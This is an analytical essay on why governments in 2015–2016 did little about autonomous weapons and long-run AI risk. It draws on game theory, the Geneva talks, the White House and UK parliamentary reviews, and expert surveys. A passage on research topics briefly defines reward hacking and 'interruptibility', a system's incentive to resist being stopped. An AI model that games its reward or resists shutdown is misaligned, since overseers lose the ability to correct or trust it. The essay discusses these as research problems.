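The July signatories and the Pentagon both expected rival states to copy each other's weapons. A simple example from game theory shows where this can lead. Suppose two rival states, A and B, must each decide whether to build autonomous weapons without knowing the other's choice. For each state, the best outcome is having the weapons alone (4), followed by neither state having them (3), both having them (2), and only its rival having them (1). The scores in parentheses are invented.

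| | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A builds** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Two rival states, A and B, must each decide whether to build a weapon. A is better off building it whether or not B does. If B refrains, building gives A a payoff of 4 instead of 3, and if B builds, it gives A 2 instead of 1. B faces the same payoffs, so both build and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if neither built. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A treaty without inspections doesn't help, because each state still gains by breaking it in secret.

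The model can also include inspectors, who catch a cheating state with probability *p*, early enough for its rival to build as well. The cheating state gets 4 if it escapes detection and 2 if the inspectors catch it, an average of 4 − 2*p*. It gets 3 by keeping to the treaty, as long as its rival does too, so it gains by cheating only if *p* is below one half. The more a state can gain by cheating, the more reliable the inspectors need to be. If being the only state with the weapons were worth 10 instead of 4, they would have to catch more than seven cheats in eight. Inspections also do little to deter a state that is already sure its rival will cheat, since it still does better by building.

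The outcome also changes if a state would rather nobody had autonomous weapons than be the only one with them. It might expect terrorists to copy them, for example, or its own public to object. Suppose building alone is worth only 2.5. The state then wants to do whatever its rival does. If it thinks the rival will build with probability *q*, refraining is worth 3 − 2*q* and building is worth 2.5 − 0.5*q*, so it should refrain only if *q* is below one third. Two states that both prefer restraint can still end up in an arms race because neither trusts the other.

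American officials' statements fit this preference for restraint better than the prisoner's dilemma. "We will not delegate lethal authority to a machine to make a decision," Work said in March 2016, according to the NZ Herald, allowing an exception for things faster than human reactions, such as cyber warfare. At the same event, he warned that a competitor might be more willing to hand authority to machines, and that the United States would then have to decide how best to compete (Agence France-Presse, *No plans for killer US military robots... yet*, 2016). He told Breaking Defense (2017) that the United States was not going to design weapons that choose their own targets, but when discussing what future AI might allow, he ruled this out only "at this time". In a prisoner's dilemma, the United States would build such weapons whether or not its rivals did, whereas Work described a country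 that would prefer not to build them but might if its rivals did.

Work also thought they probably would. In the December speech, he suggested that authoritarian governments prefer full automation because they don't trust their own people, and he quoted Russia's top general as saying that a fully robotic unit able to fight independently might soon be possible. A government that believed this, and had a threshold like the one in three above, could sincerely prefer restraint and still prepare to build.

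But a state that planned to build the weapons anyway would also claim to prefer restraint, so a better test is whether governments tried to reduce the mistrust. A state that prefers restraint should welcome inspections. Meier instead proposed a non-binding document on how states should review their own weapons, which would have given Russia and China little information about what the United States was building. Britain, Germany and Sweden were open to sharing more information, a much milder step than inspection, but Russia, China and India all called it premature. India worried that a focus on transparency would make the weapons look legitimate. Without a way to check on each other, each power was safest keeping the option to build, whichever set of scores was more accurate.

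The example also leaves out an option the United States took, which was to hold back for the moment while developing most of the technology. This option appeals to a rich country, which can build quickly if it has to, but it does nothing to reassure the country's rivals.

### The case against a ban, and the replies

The most serious argument against a ban was that autonomous weapons might save civilians. The U.S. Delegation (2015) argued that weapons had already become more precise and less likely to hit bystanders, and that autonomous ones might continue the trend. Autonomous weapons might also make governments more willing to send peacekeepers to stop atrocities, if fewer soldiers had to go. Canada's delegation asked about the dignity of the people whose lives the weapons could save.

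Russell told the UK Parliament committee in 2023 that the gain in precision "remains to be seen". A machine can learn to tell tanks from other objects in tests, but an enemy will try to fool it. Researchers had marked a toy turtle so that an algorithm misidentified it as a rifle, and Russell expected armies to print patterns on tanks to disguise them, or on lampposts to make them look like tanks. It is harder still to design a test for whether a machine can weigh military gain against harm to civilians, because the answer depends on the whole situation. These problems are good reasons not to trust the machines of 2015 or 2023, but better machines might overcome them, so the problems support a temporary halt more clearly than a permanent ban. A UN human rights investigator had proposed such a halt in 2013, and the leading military powers didn't take that up either.

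American delegates also said the weapons could reduce the danger to soldiers. Russell calls this the "sole ownership fallacy", because it holds only if the other side doesn't have them. In Ukraine, drones with human pilots had probably raised casualties among soldiers, and autonomous weapons on both sides could do the same. Russell's argument is right, but it may not persuade a general, because soldiers who face autonomous weapons are probably safer with their own than without (the difference between 2 and 1 in the table).

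Verification is difficult because the only difference between an autonomous weapon and a remotely piloted one may be software, which the owner can change after inspectors leave. In 2023, Russell proposed controlling the hardware instead. A treaty could require a physical gap between a drone's computer and its firing circuit, so that new software couldn't make the drone autonomous. Inspectors could also check that a country had enough piloting stations for its drones. A terrorist group could still convert a few civilian drones, but human pilots would be more effective at that scale. The danger comes from mass-producing autonomous weapons, which is hard to hide.

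This reply is strong for small, cheap drones, because a state would have to cheat on a large scale to gain much. It is weaker for submarines and fighter aircraft, where a few dozen might matter, and Russell accepted that those raise different questions. The great powers were probably more interested in large weapons than small ones. Work's examples included robot boats, undersea vehicles and missiles that share data on a fleet's defences.

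Britain mainly argued that existing law was enough. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review the legality of each new weapon themselves. The Foreign Office minister Tobias Ellwood defended these reviews in a May 2016 letter, printed in *UK should clarify policy, support new law on autonomous weapons* (2016) by the campaign group Article 36, which is named after the rule. He also thought that a new treaty might undermine existing law by suggesting that it was inadequate. The United States ran similar reviews, in which lawyers rejected a weapon if its intended use would cause needless suffering, if it was inherently indiscriminate, or if a treaty already banned it.

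Critics doubted that the reviews would work. Campaigners at Article 36 told the 2015 meeting that few states complied with the duty to conduct them, and that those that did applied different standards. India's delegation asked at what point a weapon that gradually gains autonomy becomes a new weapon that needs a review. Human Rights Watch (2014) argued that if existing law could deal with every objectionable weapon, the CCW would be unnecessary. Chinese delegates made the same point about the treaty on chemical weapons.

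The British argument also fails because weapons reviews don't address the July signatories' main worries, which were an arms race and black-market sales. A review only determines whether an army can use a particular weapon lawfully, so a state could review all its weapons honestly and still start an arms race.

Governments had a stronger argument when they denied that the weapons were already illegal. Some campaigners relied on the Martens Clause, an old provision under which principles of humanity and the "dictates of public conscience" still apply in war where no specific rule does. The U.S. Delegation replied that the clause doesn't prohibit any particular weapon, and Greece's delegates, who disliked the weapons, also doubted that it was a sufficient basis for a ban. But a treaty can ban a previously legal weapon, so the governments' argument shows only that a ban would need a new treaty.

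Officials heard the warning that cheap weapons would spread out of control, but hardly answered it. Human Rights Watch (2015) raised it at the November meeting on behalf of more than 3,000 AI and robotics experts. Ellwood's letter six months later gave three reasons against a treaty, none of which dealt with proliferation: existing law was sufficient, autonomy might bring benefits such as greater precision and better disaster relief, and nobody could define the weapons. According to Russell, the Congressional Research Service's briefing for US legislators on autonomous weapons left out the proliferation argument until about 2022.

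### The countries that had no plans

A desire for autonomous weapons does not fully explain the opposition to a ban, because some governments that disclaimed any plans to have them also declined to support one. Canada, France, Japan and Britain had all done so, yet backed no new law. Germany ruled out developing or acquiring the weapons but asked only for transparency measures. A ban would have stopped these countries' enemies from having weapons that the countries had already given up. Russell told the British committee that its government's policy amounted to "military suicide" if autonomous weapons turned out to be decisive in war.

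Britain's position is much less puzzling given its narrow definition of "autonomous", under which it had given up nothing its forces were likely to have. Ellwood's letter also mentions disagreement over whether a ban would cover "existing highly automated systems". Britain had such systems, including some defensive ones that could already run in automatic mode. So its position probably did reflect a military interest in keeping its current weapons and their successors, which British statements did not count as "autonomous".

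The other countries' reasons are less clear. A government's statement that it has no plans for the weapons does not bind later governments. Canada thought that existing law was broad enough, and France said it was too early to tell whether the weapons could comply with it. A government that holds these views and doubts that Russia would obey a treaty might see little point in one, even if it does not want the weapons itself.

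All four are American allies, and they may not have wanted to back a treaty that the United States opposed. Later events suggest that this concern constrained them only weakly, if at all. In September 2025, France, Germany and 12 other NATO members were among 42 states that declared the draft rules ready for negotiation, according to Moyes (2025), in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. Britain did not join them. But states that were ready to negotiate were not necessarily ready to accept a ban or even a binding treaty, and in November 2026 France and Germany still preferred a non-binding agreement.

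## Why did civilian governments do so little about long-run risk?

The obstacles to a weapons ban mostly don't apply to long-run risk. In 2015 no army was counting on AI that might escape human control, and a government didn't need Russia's consent to pay for safety research. The January signatories had also asked for very little. Civilian governments still did little. The United States and Britain are useful cases because officials and legislators there examined AI in 2016, and both countries' conclusions were published on 12 October. The American officials considered long-run risk and decided that it should hardly affect policy. In Britain it is hard to find anyone in government whose job was to consider it.

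### The White House review

In May 2016 the White House announced public workshops on AI and a working group of officials from different agencies. Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who was then deputy US chief technology officer, wrote in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* that AI could behave in surprising ways and raised difficult questions about jobs, safety and regulation. Fortune (2016) gave lost jobs and autonomous weapons as examples of possible harm.

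Officials heard the warning from people who took it seriously. They held five workshops between 24 May and 7 July, one on safety and control and the others on law, social good, emerging uses and the economy. More than 2,000 people attended, and the White House received 161 written comments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that works on long-run risk, included several of these in its selection, *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. Bostrom's institute at Oxford sent a list of research topics. A respondent from Boeing, the aircraft maker, wrote that general AI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences". Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce argued, in effect, that fears of rogue AI depend on machines becoming conscious, which Bostrom's argument doesn't require.

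The October report dealt with general AI briefly. It described "a broad chasm" between the narrow AI of the day and general AI, and agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. Experts agreed less than this suggests. A footnote in the report gave their estimates as ranging from 2030 to centuries away, and the report later cited a survey in which half the researchers gave at least even odds of general AI by 2040. The report plainly described the feared loss of control, including the possibility of human extinction. It added that this had long been a subject of science fiction, and concluded that such long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

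President Barack Obama took a similar view in an interview with Wired, which MIRI quotes. He thought general AI was still a reasonably long way off and had told his national security team to worry more about nearer threats. He did see "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" that would show it approaching. If people could see it coming over three or five decades, he said, their children or grandchildren could work out what to do.

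Obama's position makes sense if the warning signs appear early, somebody is looking for them, and governments can prepare before the technology arrives. If a government needs twenty years to prepare, a sign that appears ten years ahead is little help.

The White House published a research plan alongside the report. One of its seven strategies was to make AI systems safe and secure, and under that heading officials called for research on systems that rewrite their own software. This was close to what the January signatories had wanted. But the plan had no budget, so an agency could endorse the strategy without spending more on it. The federal government was then spending about $1.1 billion a year on unclassified AI research. One per cent of that, $11 million, would have been a large sum for AI safety research, which was still a small field.

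Officials were quicker to follow up on jobs. In October 2016 they recommended a second report on automation and employment by the end of the year, and the White House's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* appeared on 20 December. No similar report on long-run risk followed. This shows that the White House could produce a detailed study in ten weeks when it considered a subject pressing, though officials may have been right to put jobs first, since automation was already affecting workers.

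### Would the same policies have been right either way?

The White House had another argument for giving long-run risk little weight, one that didn't depend on when general AI would arrive. The officials wrote that the policies the government should adopt over the near and medium term if the fears were justified were "almost exactly the same" as those it should adopt if they were not. In their view, the best way to prepare for speculative dangers was to deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already had, and to invest in research on its longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. If this is right, the government didn't need to decide whether Bostrom or his critics were correct.

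If two answers to a question recommend the same action, there is no practical reason to settle the question before acting. But the White House's premise that the actions were the same is doubtful. Suppose a policy costs *C* and brings a benefit *B* only if the fears are justified, which has probability *p*. The policy is worth its cost when *p* × *B* is greater than *C*, or when *p* is greater than *C*/*B*. A government that was sure the fears were groundless would never adopt it. So the White House's premise amounts to claiming that hardly any policy of this kind was worth having in 2016.

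That is a strong claim when the benefit is avoiding a catastrophe. Suppose, using invented figures, that a $100 million programme would certainly prevent $1 trillion of damage if the fears were justified. The programme is worth its cost if the chance that the fears are justified is above 1 in 10,000. If the programme has only a 1% chance of working, the threshold rises to 1 in 100. Nobody in 2016 could have supplied reliable figures, and almost no programme is worth its cost if its chance of working is low enough. But the officials could not have shown that every such programme would cost more than it was worth.

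They were right that there was a good deal of overlap. Bostrom's institute had proposed four research topics to them, and most of these were useful to ordinary companies. "Scalable oversight" means getting a system to behave as intended when people can check only a little of what it does. "Reward hacking" is when a system earns its reward in a way its designers didn't intend, such as a robot vacuum cleaner that dumps out its dirt to collect it again. "Value learning" means inferring what users want from how they behave, even though people aren't perfectly rational. An employee of X, Google's laboratory for experimental products, told the White House that problems of this sort were the right ones to study to make products safer. The fourth topic, "interruptibility", means removing a system's incentive to resist being stopped. This matters much more if machines become very capable, since a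 robot vacuum cleaner in 2016 couldn't resist being switched off.

The policies would therefore partly differ on safety research. A government with no long-run worries would fund research on testing self-driving cars but probably not on interruptibility. Companies had little reason to fund such work either. The White House officials explained that firms underinvest in basic research because one firm pays for it while everyone benefits. This is even more true of research on a danger that may be decades away. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI, then a new non-profit laboratory, wrote in his comments that public money could help researchers work on getting AI to understand what its users value, before serious problems occurred.

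Monitoring progress would differ too. The officials had asked researchers how to tell that general AI was approaching. Some would look for a machine that could handle broad, untidy work, such as all the cleaning in a house. Others would look for a single method that did the work of several. The rest named specific technical problems, above all transfer learning, in which a program uses what it learned on one task to learn another faster. The officials recommended that a subcommittee report regularly to senior colleagues on these milestones, that the government follow AI in other countries, and that industry keep the government informed.

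Any government would want some of this for economic reasons, but one worried about long-run risk would also want to see companies' unpublished results and would decide in advance what to do when researchers reached a milestone. The officials foresaw that competition might make commercial laboratories more secretive, but they still relied on companies to volunteer information and did not plan a response to any milestone. The next administration then left the White House science office without a confirmed director until January 2019, which probably slowed the government further.

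The difference is largest for international agreements. If general AI might one day be dangerous enough to need limits that every major power accepts, preparing for them is slow, because officials have to get to know their counterparts in rival countries and engineers have to find ways to check compliance. If the fears are groundless, nearly all of this work is wasted. In 2016 the White House favoured more international dialogue about AI, but mostly to advance research and share its benefits. The weapons talks in Geneva show how slow agreement on limits can be.

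The two views might also conflict over funding for AI research. The report recommended more federal money for basic AI research, and Obama's chief economist, Jason Furman, had said that his biggest worry about AI was that there was not enough of it. Faster progress is plainly good to anyone unconcerned about long-run risk, but for someone who is concerned, it also leaves less time for safety research. But hardly anyone was asking the White House to slow AI down. Even the Future of Life Institute held that society should speed up safety research and not hold back the technology.

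The White House's argument holds for most of what a government would have done about AI in 2016, measured by cost, but it fails for a few fairly cheap policies that are mainly useful as preparation. Officials can easily overlook these policies when they ask whether two policy programmes are "almost" the same, because the policies make up so little of either programme.

### Nobody's job in Britain

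The British inquiry began after the government couldn't produce a short statement on AI, according to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016). The committee had requested the statement as part of its "evidence checks", in which it asked departments for the evidence behind their policies. It opened the inquiry in March 2016, received 67 written submissions and questioned 12 witnesses.

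Long-run risk came up in the opening question of the first hearing, on 24 May. According to the transcript in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016), the chair, Nicola Blackwood, contrasted Musk's remark that developing AI was like "summoning the demon" with the view that general AI was decades away. Nick Jennings, speaking for the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, said general AI was "an extremely long way away". But he wanted to involve the public at once, and thought Britain had done this too late with genetically modified crops.

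Blackwood soon turned to how the government could correct "fears and misunderstandings" and support the industry. She did ask whether there was any AI that researchers should not develop because it might do more harm than good. Philip Nelson, who chaired Britain's public research councils, answered that standards and regulation would probably be needed as the field developed, and cited air travel regulation as a model. Aviation became safe as investigators learned from a long series of crashes. That approach might not work for long-run AI risk, because the people worried about it feared an accident that might leave no one able to learn from it.

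When the committee asked about AI's effects on society, government officials replied in writing that the discussion involved lawyers, computer scientists, the national academies, the Alan Turing Institute (the national centre for data science) and the Information Commissioner's Office. The MPs pointed out that this list didn't include the government. When the committee asked again, the officials said that the government did have a role in managing any risks, and would keep working with the academies and institutes. Geoff Mulgan, the head of the innovation foundation Nesta, had described the problem a few months earlier, saying it was "currently no-one's job to work out what needs to be done".

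Civilian governments did little partly because AI concerned too many departments. Rob Buckingham, a robotics engineer, told the committee that the civil servants who ran the departments had all told him the technology would affect matters such as defence, health, housing and nuclear decommissioning. Each department has a reason to think about AI in its own field, but little reason to spend its budget on a danger that isn't specific to any field.

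British ministers were also slow to act on AI policy that had nothing to do with long-run risk. In March 2015 the science minister, Greg Clark, promised a "Leadership Council" to coordinate robotics, which the government had named as one of eight technologies in which Britain would lead the world. The council was meant to help industry grow, and business leaders wanted it, but ministers never set it up. Buckingham blamed "a change of Government and a slight change of direction" after the election that May. The government's strategy for digital skills was also overdue, and in July 2016 ministers announced the closure of the public body that had studied the future of work. Since the government hadn't managed to set up a robotics council that had business support, it was unlikely to set up a more unusual body to consider the risks of superhuman machines.

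The MPs decided it was too soon to regulate AI as a whole. They asked instead for a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Turing Institute, with members from law, philosophy, the sciences, industry and the public. It would propose principles for AI and advise the government on any limits the technology needed. Four organisations concerned with long-run risk, including CSER and the Future of Life Institute, had suggested something similar. Their model was the inquiry into fertility treatment that the philosopher Mary Warnock led in the early 1980s, which resulted in a permanent regulator.

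The commission would have made somebody responsible for long-run risk, although this would have been only a small part of its work. The MPs quoted the warning from Hawking and his colleagues that dismissing highly intelligent machines might be "our worst mistake ever", but their own list of concerns covered transparency, bias, privacy, accountability and testing.

The Turing Institute wrote to the committee within two weeks and put itself forward for a leading role, Tech Monitor reported. Ministers were less eager. Asked in December whether the White House's recommendations applied to Britain, they pointed to two Royal Society projects, one on machine learning and one on data governance with the British Academy, according to Parallel Parliament's record of the answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2016). In its response to the MPs' report, the Royal Society (2016) hoped that the data project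 would help ministers form "arrangements for governance". So ministers were waiting for advice that the academies were still preparing. This is a normal way to make policy, but it took time, and a review of data governance was unlikely to cover machines escaping human control in much depth.

The government formally replied on 16 January 2017, according to the UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*. Ottoline Leyser and Genevra Richardson, who led the data project, welcomed a "signal" that ministers would draw on expertise to establish principles and regulation for AI, the Royal Society (2017) reported. This fell well short of the permanent commission at the Turing Institute that the MPs wanted, which ministers never set up. In November 2017 they announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which could advise but not regulate. In January 2025, a later government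 agreed with MPs that Britain needed legislation specific to AI. It promised to consult on binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025).

### Where an agency was in charge

The American government did regulate some uses of AI in 2016. In August a Federal Aviation Administration rule took effect that allowed commercial flights of drones under 55 pounds, but only in daylight, below 400 feet, away from people and within sight of a licensed operator. In September the Department of Transportation issued a policy on self-driving cars, with a 15-point safety assessment for manufacturers. The assessment was guidance, not law, but the department already had the power to recall unsafe vehicles.

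The agencies responsible for drones and self-driving cars had a legal duty to prevent accidents, staff who knew the subject, and a good chance of being blamed for a crash. For long-run risk, the White House had a subcommittee that coordinated other agencies but could not make rules or spend much money. This contrast supports the view that governments do more about a risk when one agency is responsible for it. The comparison is imperfect because drones and self-driving cars already existed in 2016 and general AI did not. An agency with full responsibility for general AI might have looked at the evidence and decided to do nothing, but it would have had to explain that decision each year to the legislators who approved its budget.

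American regulators also normally have to weigh the costs of a major rule against its benefits, and nobody could put a credible figure on the benefit of avoiding a disaster with no precedent. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, told the White House that officials should avoid alarming language about runaway AI when there was no "quantifiable risk". This was reasonable advice about tone, but using the same test to decide which risks deserve attention would exclude every new kind of danger until it had caused measurable harm.

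### Why prevention wins few votes

Politicians may have had little to gain from preparing for a distant danger, even if they believed in it. To measure how voters respond to prevention, the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared federal disaster spending in American counties with the counties' votes in presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009). Some of the money was relief for people after a flood or storm, and the rest was for preparedness, which reduces the damage from the next one.

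Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for preparedness, even though they estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. Over roughly the period they studied, the government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and about $200 million on preparedness. One would expect this from politicians who respond to votes, though the study is more direct evidence of how voters behaved than of what politicians were thinking. The data are also observational, since presidents don't hand out relief at random. Healy and Malhotra could control for a county's earlier votes, but not for everything that might affect both spending and votes.

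Funding AI safety research probably wins politicians even less support than funding flood defences. Voters can see a levee, and many of them remember a flood. If safety research succeeds, voters see only that no disaster happened, perhaps thirty years after the politicians who funded it have retired.

However, neither of the 2016 cases shows that this incentive affected decisions. No official or minister is on record as saying that long-run risk would win no votes, though that is unsurprising. The American case is even slight evidence against the theory, because Obama could not stand for president again and many of the people who worked on the report were technical staff, yet they also gave long-run risk a low priority. Obama may still have cared about his party's chances in November, but a few million dollars for safety research would probably not have lost it any votes. Electoral incentives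 therefore explain a lack of enthusiasm better than they explain a refusal.

Another explanation is that people tend to neglect rare catastrophes. In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener contrasted these with the "tragedy of the commons", in which people ruin a shared resource such as a fishery by overusing it. Fishermen can see their catches shrink and learn to set limits, but nobody has had the chance to learn from a catastrophe that has never happened. Wiener gives three reasons why people neglect such a catastrophe. They judge a danger by how easily they can recall an example, and there is none to recall. They grow numb to very large numbers of deaths. And the law does little to deter anyone from causing a disaster that could destroy the courts and everyone who might sue.

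The officials in these cases did not simply neglect long-run risk, but the examples that came to their minds were from fiction. The White House report mentions science fiction. Jennings told the MPs that general AI was what "you see in the movies". Tania Mathias, who took over as the committee's interim chair, introduced its report by saying that AI had some way to go before it resembled the robots in *Star Wars*, according to Wired-Gov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016). They had no real accident to think of, so they thought of films, which are a poor reason to spend public money. This tentatively supports Wiener's first reason. The cases offer no comparable evidence on numbness to large numbers or the weakness of the law as a deterrent.

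Wiener also argued that this inability to learn from experience is a stronger reason to act early than uncertainty itself. If he is right, Obama's plan to wait for signs was riskier than it sounded. The plan would work for a danger that grows gradually and causes small accidents on the way, but much less well if the first clear sign was the disaster itself.

### The lack of technical advice in Congress

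The US Congress once had its own experts on new technology. It created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to explain technical subjects to legislators. A board with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats oversaw the office, which had about 140 permanent staff and cost about $22 million a year. It published some 750 studies before the new Republican majority stopped its funding in 1995, as part of a drive to cut spending. Afterwards members of Congress relied more on other research services, lobbyists and the witnesses they invited.

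Congress was slow to take up AI. On 30 November 2016, nearly two years after the January letter, a Senate subcommittee on space, science and competitiveness held a hearing called *The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence*. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, described it as the first congressional hearing on AI. The witnesses included Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI. By then the White House had held its workshops and published its main report, and Americans had elected a new president. The hearing introduced senators to AI but did not lead to any rules on long-run risk.

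The closure of the office may explain why the hearing came so late. If the office had still been open, with its 140 specialists, Congress might well have had a study of machine learning by 2014, after deep learning's first successes. But this is a guess about what the office would have chosen to study. Even a good study might not have alarmed anyone, since its writers would have consulted leading AI researchers, many of whom were sceptical about superhuman machines.

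The two 2016 reviews give some reason to doubt that a shortage of experts was the main problem. A computer scientist helped run the White House review, which heard from hundreds of others and still concluded that long-run risk should have little effect on policy. Britain's Parliament had kept its own small office for science and technology, and the MPs on the committee questioned some of the country's best researchers. American officials did recommend that agencies recruit AI experts and give them "seats at the table", but this was to help regulate products that contain AI, such as cars and aircraft.

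The record also shows that expert advice gave both governments a reason not to act. When they asked when general AI would arrive, the experts they listened to said it was a long way off. Officials who believed this had no strong reason to make long-run risk a priority, though they did have reason to take a few modest precautions in case the experts were wrong. Someone in government had to ask for those precautions, and in London the MPs had found that nobody was responsible for doing so.

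## How far did AI researchers agree with one another?

A minister who asked for the expert view on long-run risk in 2015 or 2016 could have heard that AI scientists saw a 50% chance of human-level machines by 2040 and a worrying chance of catastrophe afterwards. The minister could also have heard that most AI scientists doubted the whole idea of superhuman AI, which seemed to conflict with the first claim. The expert view on weapons was clearer, since many leading researchers wanted a ban and the best-known researcher to oppose one still wanted a halt.

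### Weapons

Russell wrote in Issues in Science and Technology that the signatories of the July letter included "almost the entire leadership of the field". But only people who agree with a letter sign it, and nobody recorded how many researchers read this one and declined.

A more neutral count came four years later, when Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 3,030 they contacted, 524 replied (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Of those asked, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, while only 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics. Almost a third said they would resign, or threaten to, if their own organisation decided to work on such weapons. The survey suggests that the signatories' dislike of the weapons was common in their field,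 but it had no question about a treaty, and a person can refuse to build a weapon while doubting that a ban would work.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, was probably the best-known opponent of a ban. He wrote the reply in *The Case For Banning Killer Robots*, a debate in Communications of the ACM. He argued that soldiers kill civilians so often that a machine might eventually do better. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it isn't sure of a target. It doesn't get angry or want revenge. It can combine information from many sensors faster than a person can, and it could report war crimes by the soldiers around it. Arkin also mentioned "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress fit what they see to what they expect. He thought this had contributed to an American warship, the USS Vincennes, shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

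Arkin wanted these robots only for narrow tasks such as clearing rooms or countering snipers, in wars between states where few civilians would be nearby, and with a way for people to override them. He supported a moratorium on developing and deploying them until researchers knew whether the benefits were achievable and states had agreed on definitions. He had already called a ban premature in IEEE Spectrum's *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties*, though he admitted there that even a moratorium was hard to imagine.

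Arkin and Russell disagreed about the long term but hardly at all about what armies should do next. Diplomats who called a ban premature and said the weapons might save civilians were repeating part of Arkin's argument but leaving out his call for a moratorium. The argument also depends on who owns the robots, because they can be programmed not to spare civilians. Russell pointed out that the argument assumes armies will use autonomous weapons much as they use drones, whereas other groups might use them more often and against different targets.

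A few other academics preferred regulation. Arkin cited a 2014 policy memo, *Killer robots: Regulate, don't ban*, co-written by the philosopher Vincent Müller, who also ran a survey on human-level AI with Bostrom.

Researchers and campaigners were much further apart on how soon the weapons could exist. Twenty winners of the Nobel Peace Prize, like Human Rights Watch, estimated 20 to 30 years. Russell's robotics colleagues estimated 18 months, and Russell wrote that he couldn't fathom the later date. Both estimates could have been reasonable if the two groups had different machines in mind. The roboticists were presumably thinking of a drone that finds and kills people but sometimes kills the wrong ones. The campaigners may have been thinking of a robot that obeys the laws of war better than a soldier does, which would be far harder to build. Arkin expected that robot to need a "mid- to long-term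 research agenda".

In November 2017 the Russian ambassador gave a similarly late date, angrily asking Russell why the meeting was discussing science fiction when such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. Earlier that year a Turkish manufacturer had unveiled the Kargu, a small attack drone. A UN report described Kargus hunting down retreating fighters in Libya in 2020.

### What the surveys found

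The main source of numbers on long-run risk in 2015 was *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016), a survey conducted in 2012 and 2013. Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people, and 170 replied. The median reply gave a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075 of a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Respondents also divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, assuming that such a machine arrived. On average they gave 18% to an "existential catastrophe" and another 13% to an outcome that was bad on balance.

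Officials could easily have come across these survey results. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) summarised the most-cited scientists' answers for a policy audience, and the White House almost certainly cited the same survey for its 2040 date.

The survey's weak point was its sample. Müller and Bostrom had invited four groups, and 72 of the 170 replies came from people who had attended conferences on general AI that the pair hosted in Oxford. These people were more likely to reply than the rest, with a response rate of 65%, and more worried, with an average estimate of 24% for the chance of catastrophe. Of the 100 most-cited AI authors, 29 replied, and their average estimate was 8%. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and veteran critic of AI, refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who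 hadn't replied and got three more answers, too few to tell whether the majority who hadn't replied thought differently.

The most-cited authors are probably the better guide to mainstream opinion, although there were only 29 of them. Their median date was 2050, ten years later than the whole sample's. But their average estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe was still 8%, which is hardly reassuring.

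This kind of disagreement was decades old. Müller and Bostrom mention a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists from the early 1970s. About half of those who answered a question about machines eventually taking over human affairs called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported a better survey, but slightly too late. The survey went to all 1,634 researchers who had published at the two main machine-learning conferences of 2015, and 352 answered. The invitation didn't mention the subject, which gave people like Dreyfus less reason to stay away. They answered in May and June 2016, but the results appeared only in 2017, after the White House and the British MPs had published their reports.

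The researchers estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, a harder test than Müller and Bostrom's. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance within 45 years, or by about 2061. Assuming such machines arrived, the median researcher gave a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, and 20% to an extremely good one.

Grace and her team also showed respondents an excerpt of Russell's argument that highly advanced AI might be dangerous. Seventy per cent said it pointed to a problem of at least moderate importance. But 63% thought working on this problem was less valuable at the time than working on other problems in the field, and only about 8% thought it was more valuable. Even so, 48% wanted society to give safety research in general more priority, and only 12% wanted less.

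### What the societies and the sceptics said

The two main American scientific societies for AI answered the White House's request for comments in 2016, and MIRI reprinted parts of their submissions. Stephen Smith, for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about the prospects of "superintelligent AI" as Bostrom described it. He blamed prominent people from other disciplines for reinforcing the idea, and warned against letting "false perceptions of threat" curtail research. Sven Koenig, for the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), wrote that most experts thought superhuman, broadly intelligent systems were decades away and might never exist. He complained about "celebrity non-experts", and feared that exaggerated hopes would lead to disappointment and then a backlash against the field.

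Smith also went further than the January letter. He said that research to make AI safer was "urgently needed", called for a publicly funded discipline of AI safety engineering, and suggested that the government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings.

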